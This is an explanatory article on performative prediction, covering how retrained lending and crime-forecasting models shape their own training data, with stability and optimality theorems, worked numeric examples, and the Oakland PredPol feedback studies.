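# Performative prediction and feedback loops between retrained models and their environments

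## How a deployed model changes the data it later learns from

Performative prediction is prediction in which using a model changes the data or outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which brought the idea into machine learning, opens with the usual example, bank lending. A bank estimates that a loan applicant has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so default becomes more likely. If the applicant defaults, the default goes into the records that the bank uses to fit its next model.

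Suppose 10 in 100 borrowers with a certain credit history default at the ordinary interest rate. The first model estimates their risk at 10 percent, the bank raises their rate, and 13 in 100 now default. A second model, fitted to the new records, estimates the risk at 13 percent, which gives the bank reason to raise the rate again. Each model correctly describes the records it was fitted to, but it is out of date as soon as the bank acts on it. Whether defaults level off or keep climbing depends on how strongly they respond to the score.

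A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. Training means choosing θ so that the model's predictions fit past cases. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. For example, a forecast of 0.7 and an outcome of 1 give a squared loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The cases come from a data distribution, which specifies how often each combination of features (income, payment history) and outcome (default, repayment) occurs in the population. In practice this distribution drifts, although textbook machine learning treats it as fixed. The usual remedy is retraining, which means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one and deploying it.

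Some of the drift comes from causes outside the model. A recession, for example, raises defaults whatever score the bank uses. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this kind of change exogenous. Change that the model causes is endogenous. Both kinds can produce the same rise in error, and engineers respond to both by retraining. The new model changes the interest rates that borrowers pay but has no effect on the recession.

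*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a lending model can change the data it later learns from. First, the interest rate a bank sets using the model's prediction affects whether the borrower defaults. The bank might handle this by predicting default separately for each rate. Second, applicants may change their features, such as their payment patterns, once they know that a model scores them. This is harder to repair because the old correlations between features and default break down. The second effect resembles Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Performative prediction is broader because it can happen without anyone trying to game the model, as when a navigation service congests a fast side road by sending a whole concert audience down it.

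That traffic forecast is self-negating because it makes the predicted outcome less likely, while the bank's forecast is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted outcome more likely. These labels describe the direction of the effect, not the forecast's accuracy. In the example with numbers, the first forecast was self-fulfilling but still too low. A self-negating forecast can also be useful. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them, and the forecasts turn out wrong when the help works.

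### Can a public forecast come true?

The worry that predictions can change what they predict is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible. His main reason was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes's pursuit of Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess the other's next move, and each guess gives the other a reason to move differently, so the guessing never ends. The problem is worse in an economy, where many people are guessing about one another.

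A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) describes a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect the comet. Merton also shows how a self-fulfilling prophecy can produce evidence in its own favor. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and out of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took jobs from strikebound employers, which the unionists could then cite as evidence. Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. Merton called the general pattern a "reign of error", because the prophet cites the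 course of events as proof. A bank has a similar problem when it checks its credit model against defaults it helped to cause.

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, formally replied to Morgenstern. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a compact version of the argument. A prediction can affect the outcome only if it is public. Publishing a prediction P leads to an outcome R(P), where R is the response function, and the prediction comes true if R(P) = P. Suppose P and R(P) both lie between 0 and 1. At P = 0 the outcome cannot be below the prediction, and at P = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the outcome must equal the prediction for at least one P from 0 to 1.

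Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50 in a published forecast lowers the candidate's share by a quarter of a point because some supporters stay home. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 percent, the candidate will get 57.5 percent, whereas a published forecast of 58 percent will be accurate.

The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and may never know it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Continuity also fails in ordinary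 settings. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin's public schools, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, and a jump like this can leave no forecast that matches the outcome.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to make calibrated forecasts when the forecasts influence the outcomes. Calibration means that among all cases with a forecast of 30 percent, for example, the event happens 30 percent of the time. The method uses existing algorithms that issue forecasts round by round and stay calibrated in the long run even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the forecast. They therefore also work for a population that merely reacts to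 forecasts. The forecaster runs such an algorithm for n rounds, keeps all n forecasting rules, and picks one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The forecaster does not need to know how outcomes respond to forecasts, and that response can be discontinuous. The result assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not people's features.

This answers Morgenstern rather well, but the forecasts may be of very little use. Perdomo constructs an event whose true probability is p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher, so no single forecast can equal the true probability. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it gives a calibrated forecast, because the two errors of 0.01 cancel and no test that varies continuously with the forecast can detect more than a trace of them. The average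 squared loss of this forecast is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 0.5 for a fair coin. If the forecaster always published 0, the event would happen once in a hundred times, and the loss would be 0.01. The construction is artificial and does not show that calibrated forecasts are usually this poor, but it does show that calibration alone does not guarantee better ones.

### The distribution map, stability and optimality

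Making forecasts agree with outcomes and making errors small are therefore different aims, and the framework of Perdomo and colleagues defines each. It centers on the distribution map D(θ), a causal rule that gives the distribution of data that results when the bank deploys the model with parameters θ. Under this rule, the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the bank deployed before. This is a simplification for lending, where an old default can affect a borrower's later applications.

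Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model appears twice, once in making the predictions and once in producing the data. Retraining, or repeated risk minimisation, ignores the second role. Given the current model θₜ, it picks

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

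A model θ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that for every alternative θ′

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

Retraining from a stable model returns the same model. A model θ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, so that for every alternative θ′

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

Stability compares all models on the data that θ produced, while optimality judges each model on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes stability much easier to check, because one can collect data under the current model, fit a new one, and see whether it beats the old. Checking optimality requires knowing how the population would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them.

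For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo proves that forecasts which pass a suitable set of calibration tests are stable. The definition of stability here extends to random mixtures of forecasting rules. There is no similar guarantee of optimality, as the example with the 0.01 gap shows.

One more quantity measures how strongly the world reacts. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters:

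W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the model has no effect on the data, so the stable and optimal models are both the ordinary best fit.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each case has one feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The term μX is the real connection between feature and outcome, and εθX is the effect of the forecast, which pushes the outcome toward the prediction.

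Fitting a new model to data produced under θ gives μ + εθ. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, and start with θ = 0, a model that predicts 1/2 for everyone. Retraining then gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on. Each round cuts the remaining distance to a quarter, and the sequence settles at the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.267. (Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence more generally, for suitably curved losses and a small enough ε.) The performative risk works out as

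PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4. The table follows the cases with X = +1; those with X = −1 are the mirror image and have the same loss.

| θ | Prediction | True rate after deployment | Average squared loss | Next θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.190 | 0.25 |
| 0.267 (stable) | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 | 0.267 |
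| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 0.4 (optimal) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.3 |

The stable model predicts 0.767, which is exactly the true rate. The optimal model predicts 0.9 when the true rate is 0.8, yet its average squared loss is lower. This loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the true rate q, plus the outcome's variance, q(1 − q). The stable model has no gap, but the variance is 0.179. The optimal model's gap adds 0.01, but its prediction moves the true rate to 0.8, where the variance is only 0.16, for a total loss of 0.17. The optimal model lowers its loss by changing the outcome rather than by predicting it more accurately, which researchers call steering.

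An engineer who started at the optimum would move away from it by retraining. The model would predict a rate of 0.9 but the observed rate would be 0.8, an obvious error, and retraining would correct it by changing θ to 0.3. This would reduce the loss on the old data from 0.170 to 0.160, but once the corrected model was deployed, its loss would be 0.175.

Retraining does little damage in this example, but it can lead to the worst possible model. In *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) remove the real connection by setting μ = 0, so that only the forecast biases the coin. The only stable model is then θ = 0, which predicts 1/2 for everyone. For any ε between 1/2 and 1, retraining still converges to this model, although it has the highest performative risk of any model. With ε = 0.75, a model that starts at θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.125. Retraining raises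 the loss to 0.180, then 0.210, and on towards 0.25, even though each new model fits the latest data better than the one it replaces.

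## Credit scoring: when repeated retraining settles down

In the coin example, retraining settled because each round cut the distance to the stable model to a quarter of what it had been. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version and test it on a simulated lender whose applicants adjust their financial records to look safer. Computer scientists call this setting strategic classification. An institution scores people by a rule, and the people spend money or effort changing their features to get a better score.

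The lender uses logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of default. The weights are the model's parameters θ. An applicant whose true features are x can present different features x′. A lower score is better for the applicant, but the cost of a change grows with its square, so the applicant picks the x′ that minimises

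θ·x′ + ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term is the score and the second is the cost. The minimum is at x′ = x − εθ. If the weight on credit utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) is 0.4 and ε is 0.5, every applicant presents a utilisation 0.2 lower than the true one. A larger ε makes manipulation easier and the shift bigger. When the lender changes the weights, every applicant's features move by ε times the change, so the ε in the cost is also the sensitivity ε defined earlier.

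In this setup, only applicants' features change, and these changes don't affect whether they repay. For example, someone who pays down a credit card the week before applying and runs it up again afterwards looks safer but is no more likely to repay. The setup leaves out the fact that a prediction can affect whether someone defaults by changing their interest rate.

A lender who understood how applicants respond to the weights would anticipate that response when choosing them, which retraining does not do. Game theorists call such a choice a Stackelberg equilibrium, meaning the best first move against an opponent who sees it and then replies. Here it is the same as the performatively optimal model.

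### How much response retraining can absorb

Whether retraining settles depends on ε and on two properties of the loss. Take some fixed data and plot the average loss against θ. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the curve bends: at distance d from its lowest point, the slope is at least γd. The smoothness β measures how much the slope depends on the data. If the data move by one unit, the slope at any given θ changes by at most β. (The full definition also limits how fast the slope changes with θ.)

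Write G(θ) for the model that best fits the data produced by θ, so that one round of retraining takes θ to G(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models θ and θ′,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

Each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

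The proof uses the curvature of the loss to limit how far the best fit moves when the data shift. Suppose θ and θ′ are a distance d apart, so their data distributions are at most εd apart. On the data from θ′, the slope of the loss at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the best fit there. Switching to the data from θ changes that slope by at most β times the shift, or βεd. But the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the lowest point, so the new lowest point, G(θ), is at most βεd/γ away. This limit is smaller when the loss is more sharply curved.

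With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds of retraining bring the lender's model within a thousandth of its original distance from the stable model. With a factor of 0.9, this can take 66 rounds, or more than sixteen years for a bank that retrains every quarter. The theorem requires applicants to keep responding in the same way throughout, which a bank would hardly expect over such a long period.

The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the whole distribution rather than a sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for samples, but it requires an ε below γ/(2β) and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the tolerated error multiplies the required sample size by 2¹¹, or about 2,000.

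### How retraining fails

A one-number model shows the possible results of repeated retraining. The lender predicts θ, the outcome is exactly 1 + rθ for some response r, and the loss is squared error. For this loss β equals γ, so the theorem guarantees convergence when r is between −1 and 1. The prediction that best fits the last outcome is that outcome itself, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + rθ. Perdomo and colleagues use positive r to show that their threshold cannot be raised. The table also includes negative r, which makes predictions self-negating, and every case starts at θ = 0.

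| Response r | Next four models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | settles at 0.667 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates for ever |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | grows without limit; no stable model exists |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | runs away, although θ = −2 is stable |

The last row shows that a stable model can exist without retraining reaching it. A lender who started at exactly −2 would stay there, but any small error would grow by half each round.

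Retraining can also alternate between two forecasts when borrowers' behavior changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a bank forecasts the default rate of a group of identical borrowers and offers them a repayment plan if the forecast is 1/2 or higher. With the plan nobody defaults, and without it everybody does. If the forecast is 1, nobody defaults, so the next forecast is 0. Everybody then defaults, and the forecast returns to 1. Perdomo and colleagues give this alternating sequence in abstract form. No forecast is stable, but a forecast of exactly 1/2 is optimal because it triggers the plan with the smallest possible error.

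Repeated retraining can fail to settle even when the response is smooth and arbitrarily weak. Let the loss be βyθ, with β positive and θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ, where θ is the deployed model. If the deployed θ is positive, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. The models alternate between 1 and −1 forever, even if ε is one in a million. This happens because the loss is linear in θ and so has no curvature, which means that any change in the sign of y moves the best fit from one end of the range to the other.

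Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² on large parameters fixes this by making the loss curved. Each retraining then replaces θ with −(εβ/γ)θ, so θ shrinks toward zero whenever ε is below γ/β. The logistic loss in the credit simulation also gets its guaranteed curvature from such a penalty. The lender therefore has some control over γ. A heavier penalty lets retraining converge despite a stronger response, but the model fits the data less well.

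### The simulated lender

For the simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 loan records from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on the competition site Kaggle. About 45 percent of the borrowers had defaulted. Each record has 10 features, which the researchers rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Applicants could manipulate three of these features: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The simulator is part of the software package WhyNot, whose code returns applicants to their original records before each round. They then respond to the newest model, so old manipulations do not accumulate.

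The researchers tried ε = 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a second experiment with only two features, both open to manipulation, retraining converged at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100, which gives a better idea of where the change occurs.

The theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.027, because the penalty gave γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2. Of the four values in the main experiment, the guarantee covered only 0.01, yet retraining worked at sensitivities hundreds of times higher than the threshold. This is consistent with the proof that the threshold is tight, which requires only one problem on which retraining fails just above it. The theorem covers every population with sensitivity ε, including the worst case, whereas the simulated applicants respond in a particularly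 simple way.

The applicants' responses are so simple that the failures at high ε are somewhat suspect. Every applicant shifts by the same amount, −εθ, so any linear score ranks them in the same order as before. A lender who could freely add a constant to everyone's score would cancel the shift. The first refit would return the old weights with a new constant, applicants would respond as they had before, and retraining would stop there for any ε. The simulated lender cannot do this because its penalty applies to every parameter, including the constant. Ordinary logistic regression usually does not penalize the constant.

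The high values of ε are also hard to believe as descriptions of how people behave. At ε = 100, a weight of only 0.1 on a feature shifts every applicant's value for that feature by ten standard deviations. Even at ε = 80, which is extreme by this measure, the lender's accuracy stayed close to 70 percent from round to round.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated repeated gradient descent, a form of retraining that takes less computation per round because the lender moves the weights only a small step towards the best fit. It took longer but behaved similarly, converging at small values of ε and diverging at large ones. None of the values tested met the stricter condition under which the researchers had proved that this method converges, so their proof does not explain the convergence in the simulation.

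This is fairly good evidence that retraining is more robust than the theorem suggests. It is weak evidence about credit markets because, although the loan records are real, a formula determines the applicants' behavior. Some real applicants might manipulate heavily while others never hear of the model, and the manipulation might affect repayment.

### A settled model can still be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far the stable model can be from the optimal one. Let L be the most that a fixed model's loss can change when the data move by one unit. Then

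‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, let d be the distance between the two models. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which can lower its loss by at most Lεd. This reduction must be at least as large as the initial difference, or the stable model would have a lower loss than the optimal one. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound. In the coin example with ε = 0.25, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the bound is 0.25. The actual distance between the stable value of 0.267 and the optimal value of 0.4 is 0.133.

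The bound is reassuring only when L is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which it is useless. The data consist of a single value, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ each round, so it converges to zero whenever ε is below γ/β. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε is above γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and the risk is highest at θ = 0, where retraining ends up. For example, with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10, the risk is −0.25θ², which is 0 at the stable model and −25 at either end of the range. Because L grows with the range of θ, the bound on the distance is 15, but no model in the range is more than 10 away from zero. Widening the range to ±100 raises the gap in risk from 25 to 2,500.

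The coin with no real connection between feature and outcome had the same defect. Miller and colleagues add that the gap can be arbitrarily large, and that the danger begins at γ/(2β), half the threshold for convergence. Between the two thresholds, the theorem guarantees that retraining will settle, but it may settle at the worst available point.

In a pricing example from ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* (2026), a tutorial from a machine-learning conference, a shop sets a price and demand falls as the price rises. Suppose four customers buy at a price of 6, and each increase of 1 loses one customer. A shop that treats demand as fixed sees that a slightly higher price would have earned more from the same customers, so it raises the price a little each round. It stops at a price of 10, when nobody buys and no price looks better than any other on the latest data. This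 price is stable, but the optimal price is 5, at which five customers buy and the shop takes in 25. If the shop retrained fully each round instead of taking small steps, it would never settle, because with demand treated as fixed, its loss is a straight line in the price.

To find the optimum directly, a lender has to anticipate the response to its model. Miller and colleagues show that this is tractable when the sensitivity is below γ/(2β) and a condition called mixture dominance holds. The performative risk is then convex, so it has no misleading local low points, and the lender can find the lowest point by trying nearby models and moving downhill. Mixture dominance concerns the data produced by a model partway between two others. Any fixed model's loss on these data must be no higher than the corresponding weighted average of its losses on the data from the two others.

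The risk can be convex however strongly people respond to the model, for example when their features or outcomes shift in proportion to θ, as they do in the credit simulation. For such cases, Miller and colleagues propose that the lender first estimate the size of the shift and then compute the best model from that estimate. This needs much less data than blind search, but the lender has to deploy varied models to learn how people respond, and the computed model may be poor if the shift isn't proportional.

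### Neural networks and slow responses

The convergence theorem requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) replaces this condition with convexity in the model's predictions. Squared error, for example, is convex in the prediction whatever kind of model produced it. The paper also measures how strongly the population responds to changes in the predictions rather than in the parameters. This is more natural for lending, since two networks with very different weights can give every applicant the same score, and applicants have no reason to respond differently to them.

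ICLR Blogposts reports a small experiment on the same Kaggle credit data, with a two-layer neural network in place of logistic regression. Repeated gradient descent reached a stable point even though the theorem's assumptions did not hold, which shows that a complicated model need not prevent convergence. The experiment does not show how real applicants would respond to such a model, because the applicants in it again followed a formula.

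The distribution map also ignores the time real applicants take to learn about a model. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj proposed an alternative in 2022, which Farina and Perdomo describe. In each round, the population moves only a fixed fraction of the way from its present distribution to the one the current model would eventually produce. Brown and colleagues found that retraining still converges if the loss and the sensitivity meet conditions similar to the original ones.

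A slow response from the population can even help retraining settle. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5θ and the population responds immediately, the models start from 0 and go 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, in growing swings. If the population moves only halfway each round, starting from an outcome of 0, the models go 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and settle at 0.4, because the delay averages out the overreaction. The delay does not stabilize the self-fulfilling case, 1 + 1.5θ, where each step away from the stable value is still larger than the last, though by a quarter instead of a half.

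### Keeping the old data

A lender can also fit each model to data from several past rounds, which can have a similar damping effect without relying on slow applicants. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that using earlier datasets makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems than using only the latest one.

Farina and Perdomo drop every condition on the distribution map. Their lender fits each new model to all the data collected so far. After T rounds, it picks one of the T models at random for each new applicant, as the calibrated forecaster in the previous section chose among its forecasting rules. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

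The proof again relies on algorithms that work round by round even against an adversary, and therefore against any population that merely responds to the model. The online learning algorithms used here guarantee a total loss almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. Refitting to all past data is one of these algorithms when the loss is strongly convex. Its remaining shortfall from stability is at most

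(G²/2γ) · (ln T + 1)/T,

where G is the steepest possible slope of the loss. The sensitivity ε does not appear. For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.056 after 100 observed cases and 0.008 after 1,000.

In the repayment-plan example, if the bank refits only to the latest outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it starts at 0 and refits to the average of all past outcomes, its next forecasts are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.429, and they converge to 1/2. No single stable forecast exists, but the mixture gets arbitrarily close to stable. It also approaches the optimum here, though Farina and Perdomo point out that this is not true in general.

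Their result also covers logistic regression without a penalty, although this needs a different online algorithm. They justify using a mixture on the grounds that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is well above 1. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems and doubt that one exists.

Another advantage appears when several lenders share a market. An earlier guarantee that they would settle together applied only if the squares of their individual factors εβ/γ added up to less than 1. Four lenders with a factor of 0.5 each fail this test, although any one of them would settle quickly on its own. Under Farina and Perdomo's result, the joint history of any number of lenders is a stable mixture, as long as each uses an algorithm of this kind.

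The random choice is the main drawback for a bank, because two applicants with identical records could get different scores on the same day, which would be difficult to explain. The guarantee also covers only stability, so the mixture may still be a poor one. Farina and Perdomo leave open what kind of population would make stable solutions optimal as well.

### A market that also changes by itself

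Keeping old data has an obvious cost when the economy changes, because records from before a recession describe borrowers who no longer exist. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study retraining on the latest data when part of the change is exogenous. A share α of the data comes from a distribution P that the model cannot affect but that may drift over time, and the rest responds to the model:

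Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ.

The unaffected share α weakens the feedback, so each round now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α)εβ/γ. This distance shrinks whenever the sensitivity ε is below γ/((1 − α)β). If half the applicants ignore the model, that limit doubles.

However, the stable model now moves as the economy does, and retraining follows one round behind. Suppose the stable model moves by 0.1 each round. If the factor is 0.5, the lender's distance from the stable model can build up to 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the factor is 0.9, the distance can reach 1.0. Strong feedback therefore makes a lender slower to catch up with changes unrelated to the feedback. Lee and Zrnic's general bound has the same form, with total excess loss growing with the total distance the stable model moves, divided by one minus the factor.

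The experiment uses a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers, with simulated applicants who can change some features but not others, such as age. A second simulated group does not respond to the model, and its effect on retraining depends on whether its own features are stable. When the group's average features jump at random every round, excess loss is lower if its share of the data shrinks quickly. When the group never changes, a larger and longer-lasting share makes retraining more accurate.

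Applying any of these conditions to a bank would require knowing ε, which the experiments described here assume. ICLR Blogposts calls performative prediction "a cursed field" because its motivation is practical, but a lender sees little of how deployment changes the data. The direct way to measure this effect is to use different models for different applicants and compare the results, which the tutorial considers unethical if the only purpose is to collect data. It recommends studying how predictions affect outcomes instead, such as how interest rates affect default, because banks already set rates by known rules and record who repays. This evidence still needs careful handling because banks charge the highest rates to the borrowers they already expect to default.

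## Crime forecasting in Oakland: how patrol data reinforces itself

In the credit simulation, applicants changed their own records in response to the model. In crime forecasting, the police write the records, and where they patrol affects which crimes they record. A forecast can therefore change the crime data without changing the amount of crime. Suppose a forecast sends an officer to a street where two people are dealing drugs. No resident would have called the police about it, but the officer sees the deal and records it in the database used for the next forecast. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call this a discovered incident. They distinguish it from a reported incident, which a resident tells the police about and which can enter the database wherever officers are.

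### PredPol's model

PredPol is a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. Around 38 cities used it in 2021, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Unusually for such a product, its method is public. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a version that divides a police district into boxes 150 meters square. The forecast rate of crime in box n at time t is

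λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ aω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier recorded incidents in the box. The first term, μₙ, is a constant background rate. The second comes from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The number a is how many further crimes each crime directly triggers on average, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. With a = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, for example, a burglary at once raises the forecast for its box by 0.02 crimes a day. That increase halves about every seven days.

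At four each morning the program re-estimates all these numbers from the last 365 days of records, then lists the 20 boxes with the highest rates for officers to patrol. An additional record raises a box's forecast for a few weeks through the aftershock term and for up to a year through the background rate. The calculation is the same whether a resident reported the incident or an officer came across it on a patrol the program recommended. Mohler and colleagues also point out that police may interrupt a series of aftershocks, which the model does not account for.

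### Drug records in Oakland

It is hard to check whether police records represent crime fairly because there is no complete list of crimes to compare them with. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) got around this by studying drug crime in Oakland, California, since health surveys also measure drug use. They combined a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents that matches the city's demographics, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

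The estimated drug users were spread across the city roughly in line with population, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two areas, with mostly non-white and low-income residents, had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and noted which squares it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern already in the records, without any feedback, because the simulated patrols added no new data.

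To study feedback, they simulated the year again and increased observed crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The additional crimes went into the data for later forecasts. The forecast rate in targeted squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose above its level in the first simulation, and the gap kept growing. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not how large it would have been in Oakland.

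Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human-rights statistics group HRDAG, that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Additional records in the targeted squares would raise the forecasts for those squares regardless of where drug users lived, so the feedback result does not depend on the survey.

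PredPol raised a different objection, that it does not forecast drug crime. Its spokesman explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighborhoods. Isaac (2018) answers in *Human in the Loop* that a PredPol lobbyist, in emails with San Francisco's police in 2012 and 2013, had listed drug crime among the crimes the company predicts. Whatever the company was offering, by giving this reason it concedes the main point, which is that records that depend on police discretion make poor training data. But the Oakland numbers are for drug crime, so they are weak evidence about a PredPol forecast of burglary.

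### An urn in place of the records

The simulation shows that feedback can happen but not what it leads to in the long run. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run outcome for a much simpler case, with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn represents the records, with one ball for each past incident, colored by area. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that color. If the officer discovers an incident there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. An area with 60 percent of the records therefore gets 60 percent of the patrols on average. The goal is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

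Suppose first that the officer is equally likely to discover an incident in either area, so the right split of patrols is half and half. An area with 60 percent of the balls still gets 60 percent of the patrols, which yield 60 percent of the new incidents, so on average its share stays at 60 percent. Every split is performatively stable, because the data it produces have the same split on average. The share moves around by chance early on, when the urn holds few balls, and gradually settles as the urn fills up.

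The long-run share of one color is random and follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each color, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the long-run share tends to stay closer to the initial share. Oakland's two areas with the most records had 609 and 379 past incidents. From that start, the first area's long-run share would almost certainly be between 57 and 66 percent, even if both areas had the same amount of crime. An officer who instead chose an area by coin toss each day would learn that the rates were equal.

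Now suppose a patrol discovers an incident with probability 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. The right share for B is 11/21, or 52.4 percent. From an even start, B produces that share of the new balls. But then B's share of the urn rises above half, B gets more patrols, and its share of new balls rises above 52.4 percent. At any split, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the old ones, so in the long run all the patrols go to B.

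The theorem gives no time scale for this, and with rates this close it takes an extremely long time. On average, while B's records double, A's grow by a factor of 1.88. From an even start with many balls, B's records would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion before nine patrols in ten went there. Because the urn keeps every old record, new records change each area's share less and less.

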